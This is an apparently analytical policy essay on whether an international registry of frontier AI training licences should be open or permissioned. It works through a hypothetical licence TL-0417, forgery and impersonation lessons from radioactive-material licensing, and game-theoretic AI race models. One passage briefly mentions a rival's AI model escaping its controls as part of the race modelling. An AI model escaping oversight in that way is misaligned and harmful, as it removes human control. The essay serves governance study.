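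The two agencies disagree about what counts as harm. The NRC bases its rules on prompt deaths and immediate health effects from radiation, which category 3 material is unlikely to cause. GAO also counts evacuation, clean-up and lost property. It cites a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, in which about one curie of caesium-137, less than a category 3 quantity, caused $156 million in costs.

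Changes proposed since then mostly reduce the burden on licence holders. In April, NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to the Physical Protection* (2026) proposed eight changes to the rules for categories 1 and 2, none of which adds a check on buyers' licences. One would end the weekly confirmation that category 2 material is still in place. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

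In May the NRC proposed a simpler licence for portable gauges and some other equipment, which seems to include the kind of machines in the 2007 operation. A company would register, pay a fee and certify that it understood the rules, instead of applying for an individual licence. The proposal's major provisions do not mention verification. A seller's check that a registration was real would matter more, because buyers would face less scrutiny beforehand. A third proposal, released in June, would also amend the security rules, but Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Licensing Rewrite for Advanced Nuclear Fuel Infrastructure* mainly covers its effects on the fuel industry.

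An AI regulator could leave the same gap with any threshold for checks. If operators had to look up licences only for large orders, Tallow could place many small orders with different operators and combine the results, as GAO's investigators did with their two sources. Training across several sites is harder than combining radioactive sources, but Marlpit's own run uses two sites. ControlAI's plan to license data centres at a low threshold would make splitting orders harder, if each centre also had to report what it supplied.

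### What publicity gives a forger

In their first two operations, the investigators had to get a licence from a regulator before they had one to alter. They made five applications and obtained two licences. Later, they skipped this stage by using images from the internet. NJDEP's *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials*, a notice from New Jersey's environmental regulator, reports that they took pictures of real licences and altered them to authorise category 3 quantities for the fictitious companies.

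The images were useful because sellers accepted a document as proof. If they had looked up the licence numbers, they would have found other companies' names, or nothing. A registry that shows the licence data but no image of the licence would give a forger less to copy.

Impersonation is harder to prevent because it works even on people who check the register. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority publishes a register of the firms it authorises, which investors can use to avoid unauthorised ones. Some criminals give investors a real firm's name and registration number but their own telephone number and bank details. The regulator calls this a "clone firm". An investor who looks up the registration number finds a genuine entry, which makes the fraud more convincing. The regulator advises investors to call the firm on the telephone number in the register, not the one the caller supplied.

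An open registry of training licences would help Tallow in a similar way. Because the entry for TL-0417 names Fennick and Osier, Tallow could not use the licence at a third company. But it could learn from the same field which companies to approach and how large an order would look normal. It could then pose as Marlpit and ask Osier to give a new account access to the chips.

Fennick and Osier are in a better position than a private investor because they would deal with Marlpit over months and could confirm each new account through a contact in the registry. Few criminals could pay for a frontier run. Even so, an open registry would make impersonation easier. A lookup that shows a licence only to someone who already has its number would give away less, as long as the numbers were hard to guess. A number like TL-0417 is a poor choice because it suggests that TL-0416 also exists.

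### Catching a bad grant

Public scrutiny is most useful against improperly granted licences. In the American operations, the company that got a licence in 2007 had only a post-office box for an address, and the one that got a licence in the second operation had an empty unit. If a public list had included addresses, anyone could have gone to look. But somebody would have had to be curious about one small company among more than 20,000 licence holders, so n in the formula would probably have been close to zero.

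Expert reviewers did not spot the careless regulator either. The NRC regularly reviews the licensing programmes of the agreement states and its own offices, and GAO reports that the regulator that licensed the empty unit had been rated satisfactory in every area at its latest review. One of the two regulators that refused a licence had recently been under extra supervision because of weaknesses in its licensing staff. Between 2009 and 2013, the reviews did find three states that had not consistently followed the guidance on checking applicants. These reviewers could examine how a regulator had handled its applications, which readers of a public list could not do.

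A frontier registry would have so few entries that outsiders could easily read them all, but they would lack the facts to spot a bad grant. A fictitious company is unlikely to get far with a licence for 10^27 FLOP. A bad grant would more plausibly go to a real company whose safety plan the issuer had barely read, and its entry would look the same as one that followed a thorough review.

Readers could still compare entries to see whether one company gets lighter conditions. Journalists could trace a financial link between an official and an applicant, as they have done with open registers of company ownership. An official who expected such scrutiny might be less willing to take a bribe. But the record specified so far would reveal little about carelessness over a single application. Publishing the application date, the independent evaluator's name and a short statement of reasons would give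 outsiders something to check, and need not disclose the compute cap or the sites.

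## What would rivals learn from an open registry, and from a permissioned one?

A rival developer could use the cap and the dates in TL-0417 to estimate how many chips Marlpit needs, and from that what the run will cost and when the model might come out. The release date estimate would be useful, but the cost estimate could be several times too high or too low. A permissioned registry would not keep these facts from every rival, because some companies that rent out data centres also build frontier models.

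### From the cap to the chips

The compute in a training run is the product of four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory and other chips. The open record contains the total FLOP and the training time, so a rival needs only the speed and the utilisation to calculate the number of chips.

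In Marlpit's 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds, a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 35% would perform about 3.6 × 10^21 operations. Marlpit would therefore need about 275,000 of these chips to reach 10^27 operations. At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and networking, they would draw roughly 385 MW. The figure of 1.4 kW per chip is consistent with a real contract. According to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*, Anthropic agreed in May to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 1.4 kW per chip.

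The rival's two guesses, about utilisation and chip speed, matter a great deal. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, assumes utilisation of 15% to 35%. A chip works faster when it uses fewer digits for each number, and is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates assumes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers.

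| Peak speed per chip | At 35% utilisation | At 15% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s (16-bit) | 275,000 chips, 385 MW | 640,000 chips, 900 MW |
| 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s (8-bit) | 140,000 chips, 195 MW | 320,000 chips, 450 MW |

The largest estimate is nearly five times the smallest. An experienced developer knows what its own engineers achieve and which chips are on the market, so it could narrow the range more easily than a journalist with the same record.

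### Cost, release date and strategy

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion to build per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling. At that rate, 385 MW would cost about $15 billion. Marlpit would use it for only 120 days. If the owners recovered their money over five years, those days would account for just under $1 billion, before electricity and profit.

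Renting costs far more. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia processors, or about $8,400 each a month, according to a securities filing of 5 June described in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Centres de données* (2026). At that price, renting Marlpit's 275,000 chips for the run would cost about $9 billion. That is probably too high, because Google may be renting faster chips, and Marlpit would need fewer of those. The Anthropic contract suggests a cost of about $6 billion, if the two contracts together are worth $26 billion a year, as Asianet Newsable reports. A rival that knew the cap and the dates but not the price could therefore put the cost anywhere between $1 billion and $9 billion.

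A rival could estimate the release date more closely. When Epoch AI compares a company's spending with its models, it matches each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, because developers pay for the compute several months before a release. By that rule, a run that ends on 28 June would lead to a release around the end of September. Epoch AI uses the rule to match totals, so it may not fit a single developer, which might spend longer on testing. Still, a rival that read the entry on 1 March would have about seven months' warning.

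Rivals could also learn from the safety conditions. Marlpit must stop for an independent evaluation after every 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which at an even pace means every 30 days. If the status changed to "suspended" at the end of April, a rival could guess that the second evaluation had gone badly.

A competitor with seven months' notice could enlarge its own next model or release it before September. It could also save money by dropping a planned model that Marlpit's would outclass. Since the record names Marlpit's suppliers, the competitor could try to book Fennick's remaining chips to keep Marlpit from expanding. Nobody has measured which of these options developers would choose, because no register of planned training runs exists. Whether their reactions would make an AI race more dangerous is a separate question.

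One licence would still show only part of a developer's activity. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of research and development compute spending at all three companies it studied. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, roughly half of them to serve customers. An H100 is about as fast as the chip in the example, so Marlpit's run would use about a sixth of a fleet that size. From the record alone, a rival could not tell whether Marlpit had such a fleet or had committed all its resources to one model.

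### Padding the cap and bundling the runs

Marlpit could mislead its rivals by requesting a higher cap than it needed. If it had a cap of 10^27 FLOP but planned to use only 4 × 10^26, they would overestimate its chips by a factor of two and a half. A longer period would have the opposite effect, since a rival that spread the same cap over 240 days would infer half as many chips.

Padding the cap also raises the safety limit. Fennick and Osier would supply compute up to the padded figure, so Marlpit could train a larger model than the one it had described to the issuer. State B could no longer tell from the caps how large State A's training runs would be. An issuer therefore has good reason to refuse a margin that the developer can't explain. It could instead publish a range, such as 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and give the exact cap only to the operators and other states, so the limit would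 still hold.

A licence that covered several runs would reveal less to rivals. If TL-0417 allowed Marlpit 10^27 FLOP over a year, a rival could not tell whether to expect one large model or four smaller ones. Spread evenly over the year, that compute would imply about 90,000 chips, a third of what Marlpit would need to use it all in a single 120-day run. But the issuer would have to examine each run and attach conditions to it, and if those details went into a private annex, the public entry would be of little use to anyone checking the issuer's work.

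Leaving out the holder's name would hide less from rivals, because so few developers train at this scale. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with over 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A rival could probably identify an unnamed holder from the sites and dates.

### Which facts companies may call sensitive

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, including before and during training, and to be open about how they did so. They made an exception for information that would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, reviewed the facts a company could share before a run and considered what this exception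 might cover.

| Fact | Why a company may want to withhold it | Why others may want it | In TL-0417? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Rivals learn about release dates, performance and costs, and may change their plans to compete | Evaluators, schools and job centres can prepare | Yes |
| Compute | Rivals learn about performance and costs | Governments can see whether the run crosses a threshold, and anyone can predict capability and energy use | Yes |
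| Training data | Rivals learn of valuable datasets; copyright holders may find evidence for lawsuits | Governments can look for biological data that might give the model dangerous abilities | No |
| Expected capability | Rivals learn about performance and costs | The public can prepare, and can later check the prediction | No |
| Location, ownership, energy source and size of the data centre | Rivals learn about costs; attackers learn where to strike | Governments can check that nobody is training in secret | Sites and operators only |
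| Security measures | Attackers learn about weaknesses | Governments can see whether the company needs help | Yes, as SL3 |
| Monitoring during the run | Attackers may learn about weaknesses | The public can see that the company is watching for surprises | Evaluation intervals only |
| Evaluators, and the time and resources they get | Little reason, since companies often publish this after training | The public can judge how serious the testing is | No |

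Belfield sees little burden in supplying this information, because a company planning such an expensive run already has it. For dates, compute, data, capability and location, he concludes that someone must weigh the costs against the benefits, but he does not say which are greater. His paper is therefore more useful for its list of objections than for deciding which fields to publish.

The objections to an open registry are stronger for a whole record than for a single field. Belfield wants governments to compare a training run's dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability. Researchers have found fairly regular relations between these, known as scaling laws, so a figure that does not fit the others should prompt questions. A rival who could read the whole record could make the same comparison to predict how good the model will be.

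A rival would also have more reason to believe a licence record than a company's announcement. Developers sometimes boast about future models to impress investors or discourage competitors, and rivals can discount those claims. An official permit for 10^27 FLOP at two named sites would be harder to dismiss.

### What outsiders can see already

A very large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, and then looks for cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Almost all the electricity that the chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment is a guide to the power of the computers inside:

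IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. Epoch AI finds the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and networking equipment. At a Google data centre in Omaha, for example, its researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Permits are also useful on their own, because backup generators run on diesel and usually need an air-quality permit that lists their number and capacity.

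Epoch AI judges that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its model once gave a badly wrong estimate of 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin, because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling for another. The method does not yet work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside.

Epoch AI now covers 96 data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. On 6 November 2026 it put its coverage at 45% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 78%). The five sites with the most power range from 473 MW in Malaysia to 1,037 MW in Indiana, so any of them could host a run of Marlpit's size. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Outsiders can estimate a site's power without its owner's cooperation. Cottier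 and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI.

These methods reveal much less about who is using a site, and when. Epoch AI knows some tenants, but notes that the arrangement between an AI company and its cloud provider is often secret. Satellite images of Harrow Fen might show that Fennick had room for the 165,000 chips its share of TL-0417 requires, but not that Marlpit had booked them from 1 March for a single run. An open registry would show the tenant, the dates and the amount of compute.

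A rival could combine the two sources to estimate Marlpit's utilisation, which neither source contains. If satellite images showed that Marlpit's two sites had 385 MW in total, the rival could put that figure, the cap and the dates into the formula and get a utilisation of 35%. Developers spend a lot of effort on raising utilisation, so the figure is a measure of Marlpit's engineering. Given the error in the power estimate, the answer would lie between about 25% and 49%, and a padded cap would make it worthless.

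### What developers no longer publish

Leading developers used to publish the compute behind their models. Mulani and Whittlestone note in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that OpenAI stopped with GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter count, dataset size or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive models. It adds that recent comparisons between American and Chinese models are uncertain because the American developers have not directly reported their training compute.

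*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their openness. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, and training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The average fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and stricter versions of others, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published a compute figure of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and none in 2025.

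Outsiders can still estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run, counting the operations that the model's design implies, or comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute they know. All three methods are easiest after the model's release. An open registry would give rivals, before training begins, a figure that many developers now withhold even after release, so I expect those developers would strongly oppose it.

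Companies will pay for information of this kind. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses satellite images in a model of data-centre activity that it sells to companies for purposes including business intelligence. SemiAnalysis's customers can therefore already buy an estimate of Fennick's capacity, which weakens the case for keeping a site's size secret. The sales don't show what buyers do with the estimates.

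### Thieves and saboteurs

The same fields could help attackers. Belfield quotes a 2024 warning from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that hostile actors could disable or manipulate advanced models. A saboteur trying to damage the data centre or corrupt the training data would need to know where Marlpit was working and when it started. A thief would be more interested in the end of June, when the finished weights were at the two sites but Marlpit had not yet released the model.

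Belfield doubts that naming the site would add much danger. He expects the location of a frontier run to become increasingly obvious, because a 1 GW data centre is too large to be the best choice for serving customers and makes economic sense only for training. I find this only partly convincing. Marlpit needs much less than 1 GW, and developers do use sites of several hundred megawatts to serve customers. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it said the deal would let it raise customers' usage limits, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported. An attacker who saw a large data centre could not be sure it held an unreleased model, but an entry in an open registry would confirm it.

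Whether to publish the security level is easier to decide. Belfield would have companies state publicly only that their security is good enough to meet their commitments, and give the level and the details to their home governments. If TL-0417 publicly listed "SL3", a foreign intelligence service would know that Marlpit's defences were not designed to stop it. The public would learn nearly as much from "Meets the licence conditions". The issuer could delay disclosing the sites.

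Secrecy about the dates could also leave Marlpit less protected, because national cyber agencies could help defend a run if they knew when it was due. But they could get the dates from the issuer without any public entry, so this is an argument for telling governments rather than everyone.

### Rivals with accreditation

Restricting the registry to operators and states would shut out most journalists and criminals, but not all competitors, because some operators also develop AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, as Epoch AI explains. Google trains some of the most capable models, and Microsoft and Amazon also have their own. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

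A permissioned registry might be less fair than an open one if every accredited operator could read every record. Of the five leading developers in Epoch AI's survey, Google, Meta and SpaceX own data centres and would presumably be accredited. Each could then study the plans of the other four, while OpenAI and Anthropic might see nothing. In an open registry, all five would at least have the same information.

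A landlord already knows a good deal about its own tenants. SpaceX does not need a registry to find out how much of Colossus 1 Anthropic is using. What it would gain is information about runs at other companies' sites. How much depends on what it can read:

| What Fennick can read | What it learns about Marlpit | What it learns about other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Every record | The full cap, the dates, the conditions and Osier's share | The same for each of them |
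| Whole records of licences presented to it | The full cap, the dates, the conditions and Osier's share | Nothing, unless they are also its customers |
| Only its own part of licences presented to it | That Marlpit may use up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP at Harrow Fen on those dates | Nothing, unless they are also its customers |

Fennick needs only the last of these to decide whether to supply the chips, and it would learn almost nothing new because it already has Marlpit's order. If it could read the whole record, it would find out that Marlpit had a second supplier and how much that supplier was providing, which could help Fennick negotiate the price. Under the narrow rule, though, Fennick could no longer notice that the parts added up to more than the cap, so the issuer would have to check that itself.

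If operators can read a licence only after the developer presents it, who learns of the developer's plans also depends on when the developer presents it. If Marlpit had to show TL-0417 to get a quotation, it might reveal its plan to four or five operators before choosing two. The issuer could avoid this by opening the record only to the operators named in it.

States need to see every record, but they also compete in AI, and some would be tempted to pass what they read to a company at home. The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers, as does the chance of catching a false entry. If 40 accredited readers each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the records in a given year, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did. These figures are illustrative, but the records in a permissioned registry could easily end up secret only from those without good contacts.

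Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a much smaller group of readers for Britain. Developers would voluntarily send the government reports on their training runs, ideally at least a month before training began. The reports would cover the FLOP, the training time, the number and type of chips, the location and the provider, which is more than TL-0417 contains. Only a few trusted officials could read the full versions. Mulani and Whittlestone still treated leaks to other developers as a serious risk, and thought that companies would not take part unless the government did too. Secrecy would be much harder to maintain in an international registry with dozens of states and operators.

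### When competitors share their plans

Competition authorities are wary of rivals that exchange plans, because companies that know each other's costs and release dates can avoid competing without making an agreement. Two developers that could see each other's release dates might space out their launches, and cloud companies that knew how much capacity was booked might feel less pressure to cut prices.

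Belfield argues that sharing such information with the public or with governments should not raise competition concerns, unlike sharing it privately among a select group of competitors. By that reasoning, an open registry is fairly safe, and so is one that only governments can read. A permissioned registry that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX could all search would look more like the private exchange. The companies could reply that a public authority ran it, and Belfield does suggest a government process or a third party as a safeguard when competitors share details of their security. But in his example the safeguard works because somebody stands between the competitors, and a government that simply passed each company's dates and compute on to the others would not provide that separation.

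He also recommends that competitors share only what is necessary. For an operator, that means the part of the licence that covers its own sites.

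## Does knowing a rival's progress make an AI race safer?

A competitor that read Marlpit's entry in March might cut short its own safety tests to release first. Economists and philosophers have studied such reactions with mathematical models of races. In the two models closest to the question, learning a rival's strength makes competitors more careful if they find they are far apart in strength and more reckless if they are close. However, a licence record is a weak guide to strength, and an enforced licence would limit how recklessly anyone could respond.

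### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions lower a team's score, which is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

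A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of capabilities, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score in the race, which matters little if capabilities run up to 10 but a great deal if they run only up to 0.5.

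The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. For two teams, it depends on what they know:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = μ/(2e).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team's safety equals the gap between them divided by e.

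A result above 1 means complete safety.

Suppose μ is 2, e is 1, Marlpit's capability is 1.6, and the capability of Quern AI, an invented rival, is 1.4. If each knows only its own capability, Marlpit chooses a safety level of 0.8 and Quern chooses 0.7. Marlpit wins with a score of 0.8 to Quern's 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

If both teams' capabilities are public, Quern would drop every precaution to score 1.4, because it gains nothing from Marlpit's success. Marlpit has to match that score (the stronger team wins a tie), so it cuts its safety to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If Quern's capability were only 0.4, publicity would reduce the risk from 20% to zero, because Marlpit would see that it could take every precaution and still win.

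The table uses the general formulas to average the risk over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Enmity e | Range μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones do not need to. A reckless team can therefore win only if its rival is also weak, and when ability matters a lot (large μ), the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When both capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. Making capabilities public is therefore more dangerous when μ is large. It can be safer when ability matters little and the teams are less hostile,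 as in the fourth row.

A company that applies to use 10^27 FLOP knows a good deal about its own abilities, so the case in which nobody knows anything has little bearing on a registry. The relevant change is from knowing only one's own capability to knowing everyone's. In the table, the effect of that change ranges from 14 points safer to 15 points more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Trust would reduce enmity, and lower enmity reduces the risk in all three cases.

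### Adding luck to the race

The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. In their model two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and if their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning, so it gains almost nothing by sacrificing safety to get that lead. At m = 6, the same lead gives it a 65% chance. In the limit of infinite m, the state with the higher score always wins, and the model is the same as the earlier one.

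Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low, because it stops weak states from taking risks in a race they are unlikely to win. It is more dangerous when decisiveness and enmity are both high, because close rivals then know that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the outcome. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge became more dangerous at a decisiveness (m) of 6. The added risk does not keep growing as m rises. With the same settings and an unlimited m, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

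It is hard to say which side of the dividing line frontier AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and researchers are sure of the key quantities. Training larger versions of known models fits that description, since scaling laws let developers predict much of the result. But a developer that releases its model second can still sell it, so losing a round harms a company much less than losing a race for a decisive weapon would harm a state. This suggests that enmity is lower between companies than between their governments.

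In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. This raises the risk whatever the states know about each other, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. This version is closer to AI development, where Quern's AI model could escape its controls even if Marlpit had released a better one first.

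### When secrecy makes a rival look stronger

A state that cannot see its rival's progress may overestimate it and take risks to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the race for intercontinental ballistic missiles. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

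They also cite Albert Einstein, whom *Newsweek* quoted in 1947 as saying he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

Both examples show that fear of a rival's imagined lead can start a race, but they are weaker evidence that knowing the truth would stop it. After learning how few missiles the Soviet Union had, the United States increased its own from 40 in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves note, citing Daniel Ellsberg's history of nuclear planning, that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

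Their other cases fit the model's more worrying prediction. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States, which was close behind, revived a delayed programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no comparable race. These cases illustrate the argument but do not test it, because there are only one or two for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, and they differ in many other ways.

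Khrushchev's boast also shows that public information can be misleading. A padded cap could have the same effect, leading Quern to race against a model that nobody was building.

Knowing the true gap between them can also help rivals make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* models a technology competition in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, whether the pact can hold depends on the size of the gap, so both sides need some idea of it. A licence record could help them estimate it, though two governments could also exchange the figures privately during negotiations.

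### Openness about what?

The race models treat information as a single quantity. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the effect of information depends on what it is about, and he judges each kind of openness separately.

| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's verdict | Matching fields in TL-0417 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risks | Clearly good, as long as it does not reveal too much else | Safety conditions, in outline |
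| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: it helps society to prepare but may intensify a race | Cap and dates |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good, because it can build trust | None |
| Scientific methods and source code | Good in the short term, but may tighten the race near its end | None |

The danger he describes in the last row comes from developers becoming equally able. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leader has too small a lead to stop without losing it. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A leader with a year's advantage can spend the six months, but one with a month's advantage would lose the lead to a less careful competitor.

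A licence record contains no algorithms or code, so Quern could not use it to copy Marlpit's work. But if Marlpit's status changed to "suspended", Quern would know it had a chance to overtake, so Marlpit might hesitate to report a safety problem. An issuer could reduce this pressure by telling the operators at once and updating the public entry later.

Bostrom also observes that developers may direct disclosures about capabilities to audiences they expect to be constructive. He notes that some people fear a wide public debate would produce more argument than understanding, while others think the stakes are too high to leave to programmers, executives and officials. His distinctions suggest letting different readers see different fields of a registry. The public could see the safety conditions, except for details that would help an attacker, such as the security level, even if only states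 could see the cap.

### A licensed race is a different race

The race models assume that rivals learn each other's capability, whereas a registry would show them permitted compute. Quern could estimate Marlpit's chips and release date from the cap, but not the quality of its algorithms or data, which could leave two developers with identical caps far apart in capability. An open registry would therefore give Quern more information than the models' private case and less than their public case. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information as a possible refinement but do not solve that case, and their results do not guarantee that its risk would fall between the risks in the other two.

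Several developers would also be reading each other's registry entries during the race and responding to them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) doesn't capture this, because it has only two players, who each choose once between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). It lists a sequence of moves and more players as extensions for later work.

Licence conditions change the result more than any of this. In the race models, teams can cut safety as far as they like. Suppose instead that State A and State B enforce a minimum safety level of 0.7 for every licensed developer. Quern, whose capability is 1.4, could then score no more than 0.7. Marlpit could match that with a safety level of 0.9, so with both capabilities public the risk of disaster would be 10% instead of 80%. If each team knows only its own capability, solving the equations again with the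 same minimum gives a risk of about 5%. Secrecy would still be safer in this example, but by five percentage points instead of sixty.

| Marlpit 1.6, Quern 1.4, enmity 1, μ = 2 | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum level of safety | 20% | 80% |
| Enforced minimum of 0.7 | About 5% | 10% |

Publicity can do less harm when the licences work better. The worst combination would be to publish every cap but not enforce the licence conditions. This is a reason to start cautiously and open more fields once outsiders can see that issuers suspend licences when developers break the conditions.

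If issuers gave every leading developer the same compute cap, they would remove one of the differences between competitors, and publicity makes rivals reckless when they are close. The cap would also stop Quern from answering TL-0417 with a much larger run unless State B's regulator agreed, so Quern would have good reason to show the regulator the entry and ask for a higher cap. State B might grant it to keep a national company competitive, and the race would then be between issuers instead of developers. Agreed limits on the caps would prevent this, but restricting the registry to states and operators would not, because State B could still read the entry.

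### How much must a state show?

State B needs information about State A's developers even if the developers would be safer knowing less about each other, because it will not hold its own companies back if it suspects that State A is secretly letting Marlpit get ahead. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) identifies this need for assurance as the main obstacle to arms agreements. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack or outcompete.

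Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. If the first state cheats, its secret programme has a probability λ of succeeding in each period, and monitoring has a probability τ of catching it when it has not yet succeeded. Leaving aside the discount for future gains, the first state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the largest reward the agreement can offer a state for complying, which the state loses if it is caught. G is what the state gains from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. The transparency requirement is the minimum rate at which monitoring must catch a secret programme. With S = 5, G = 20 and k = 0.5, it is 22% for a programme with a 10% chance of success per period and 62.5% for one with a 20% chance.

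An arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state may prefer to exploit the military secrets it learns instead of keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman find that these requirements conflicted in Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors because it expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow the government. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers did limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections.

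Whether the two requirements conflict depends on what the states want to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare making fissile material, which is slow and takes place in a few large plants, with turning it into weapons, which a state can do quickly in a small building and disguise as conventional explosives testing. Frontier training needs large facilities, as making fissile material does, but a state could disguise it easily, as it could weapons work. Satellites can find a data centre, but from outside, one training an illegal model looks much like one running models for customers.

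On this scale a licence record reveals little about compliance. TL-0417 is State A's own account of what it permitted, and a secret run would have no entry. State B could compare the list with activity at large sites and ask for an explanation when one appeared busy but had no licensed run, though the site might just be serving customers. To detect cheating with any confidence, State B would need measurements from the chips or visits by inspectors.

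The record also exposes fairly little, at least to another state. That state could use the sites and dates to plan a theft or an attack, but commercial data centres usually hold fewer military secrets than weapons factories. Coe and Vaynman expect the exposure to be greater for states where the government controls the press and the military owns the relevant sites. Two states that published identical records might therefore give up very different amounts of secrecy. Coe and Vaynman also warn that voluntary reports may let readers infer facts that a state did not mean to disclose, as Quern could with the cap.

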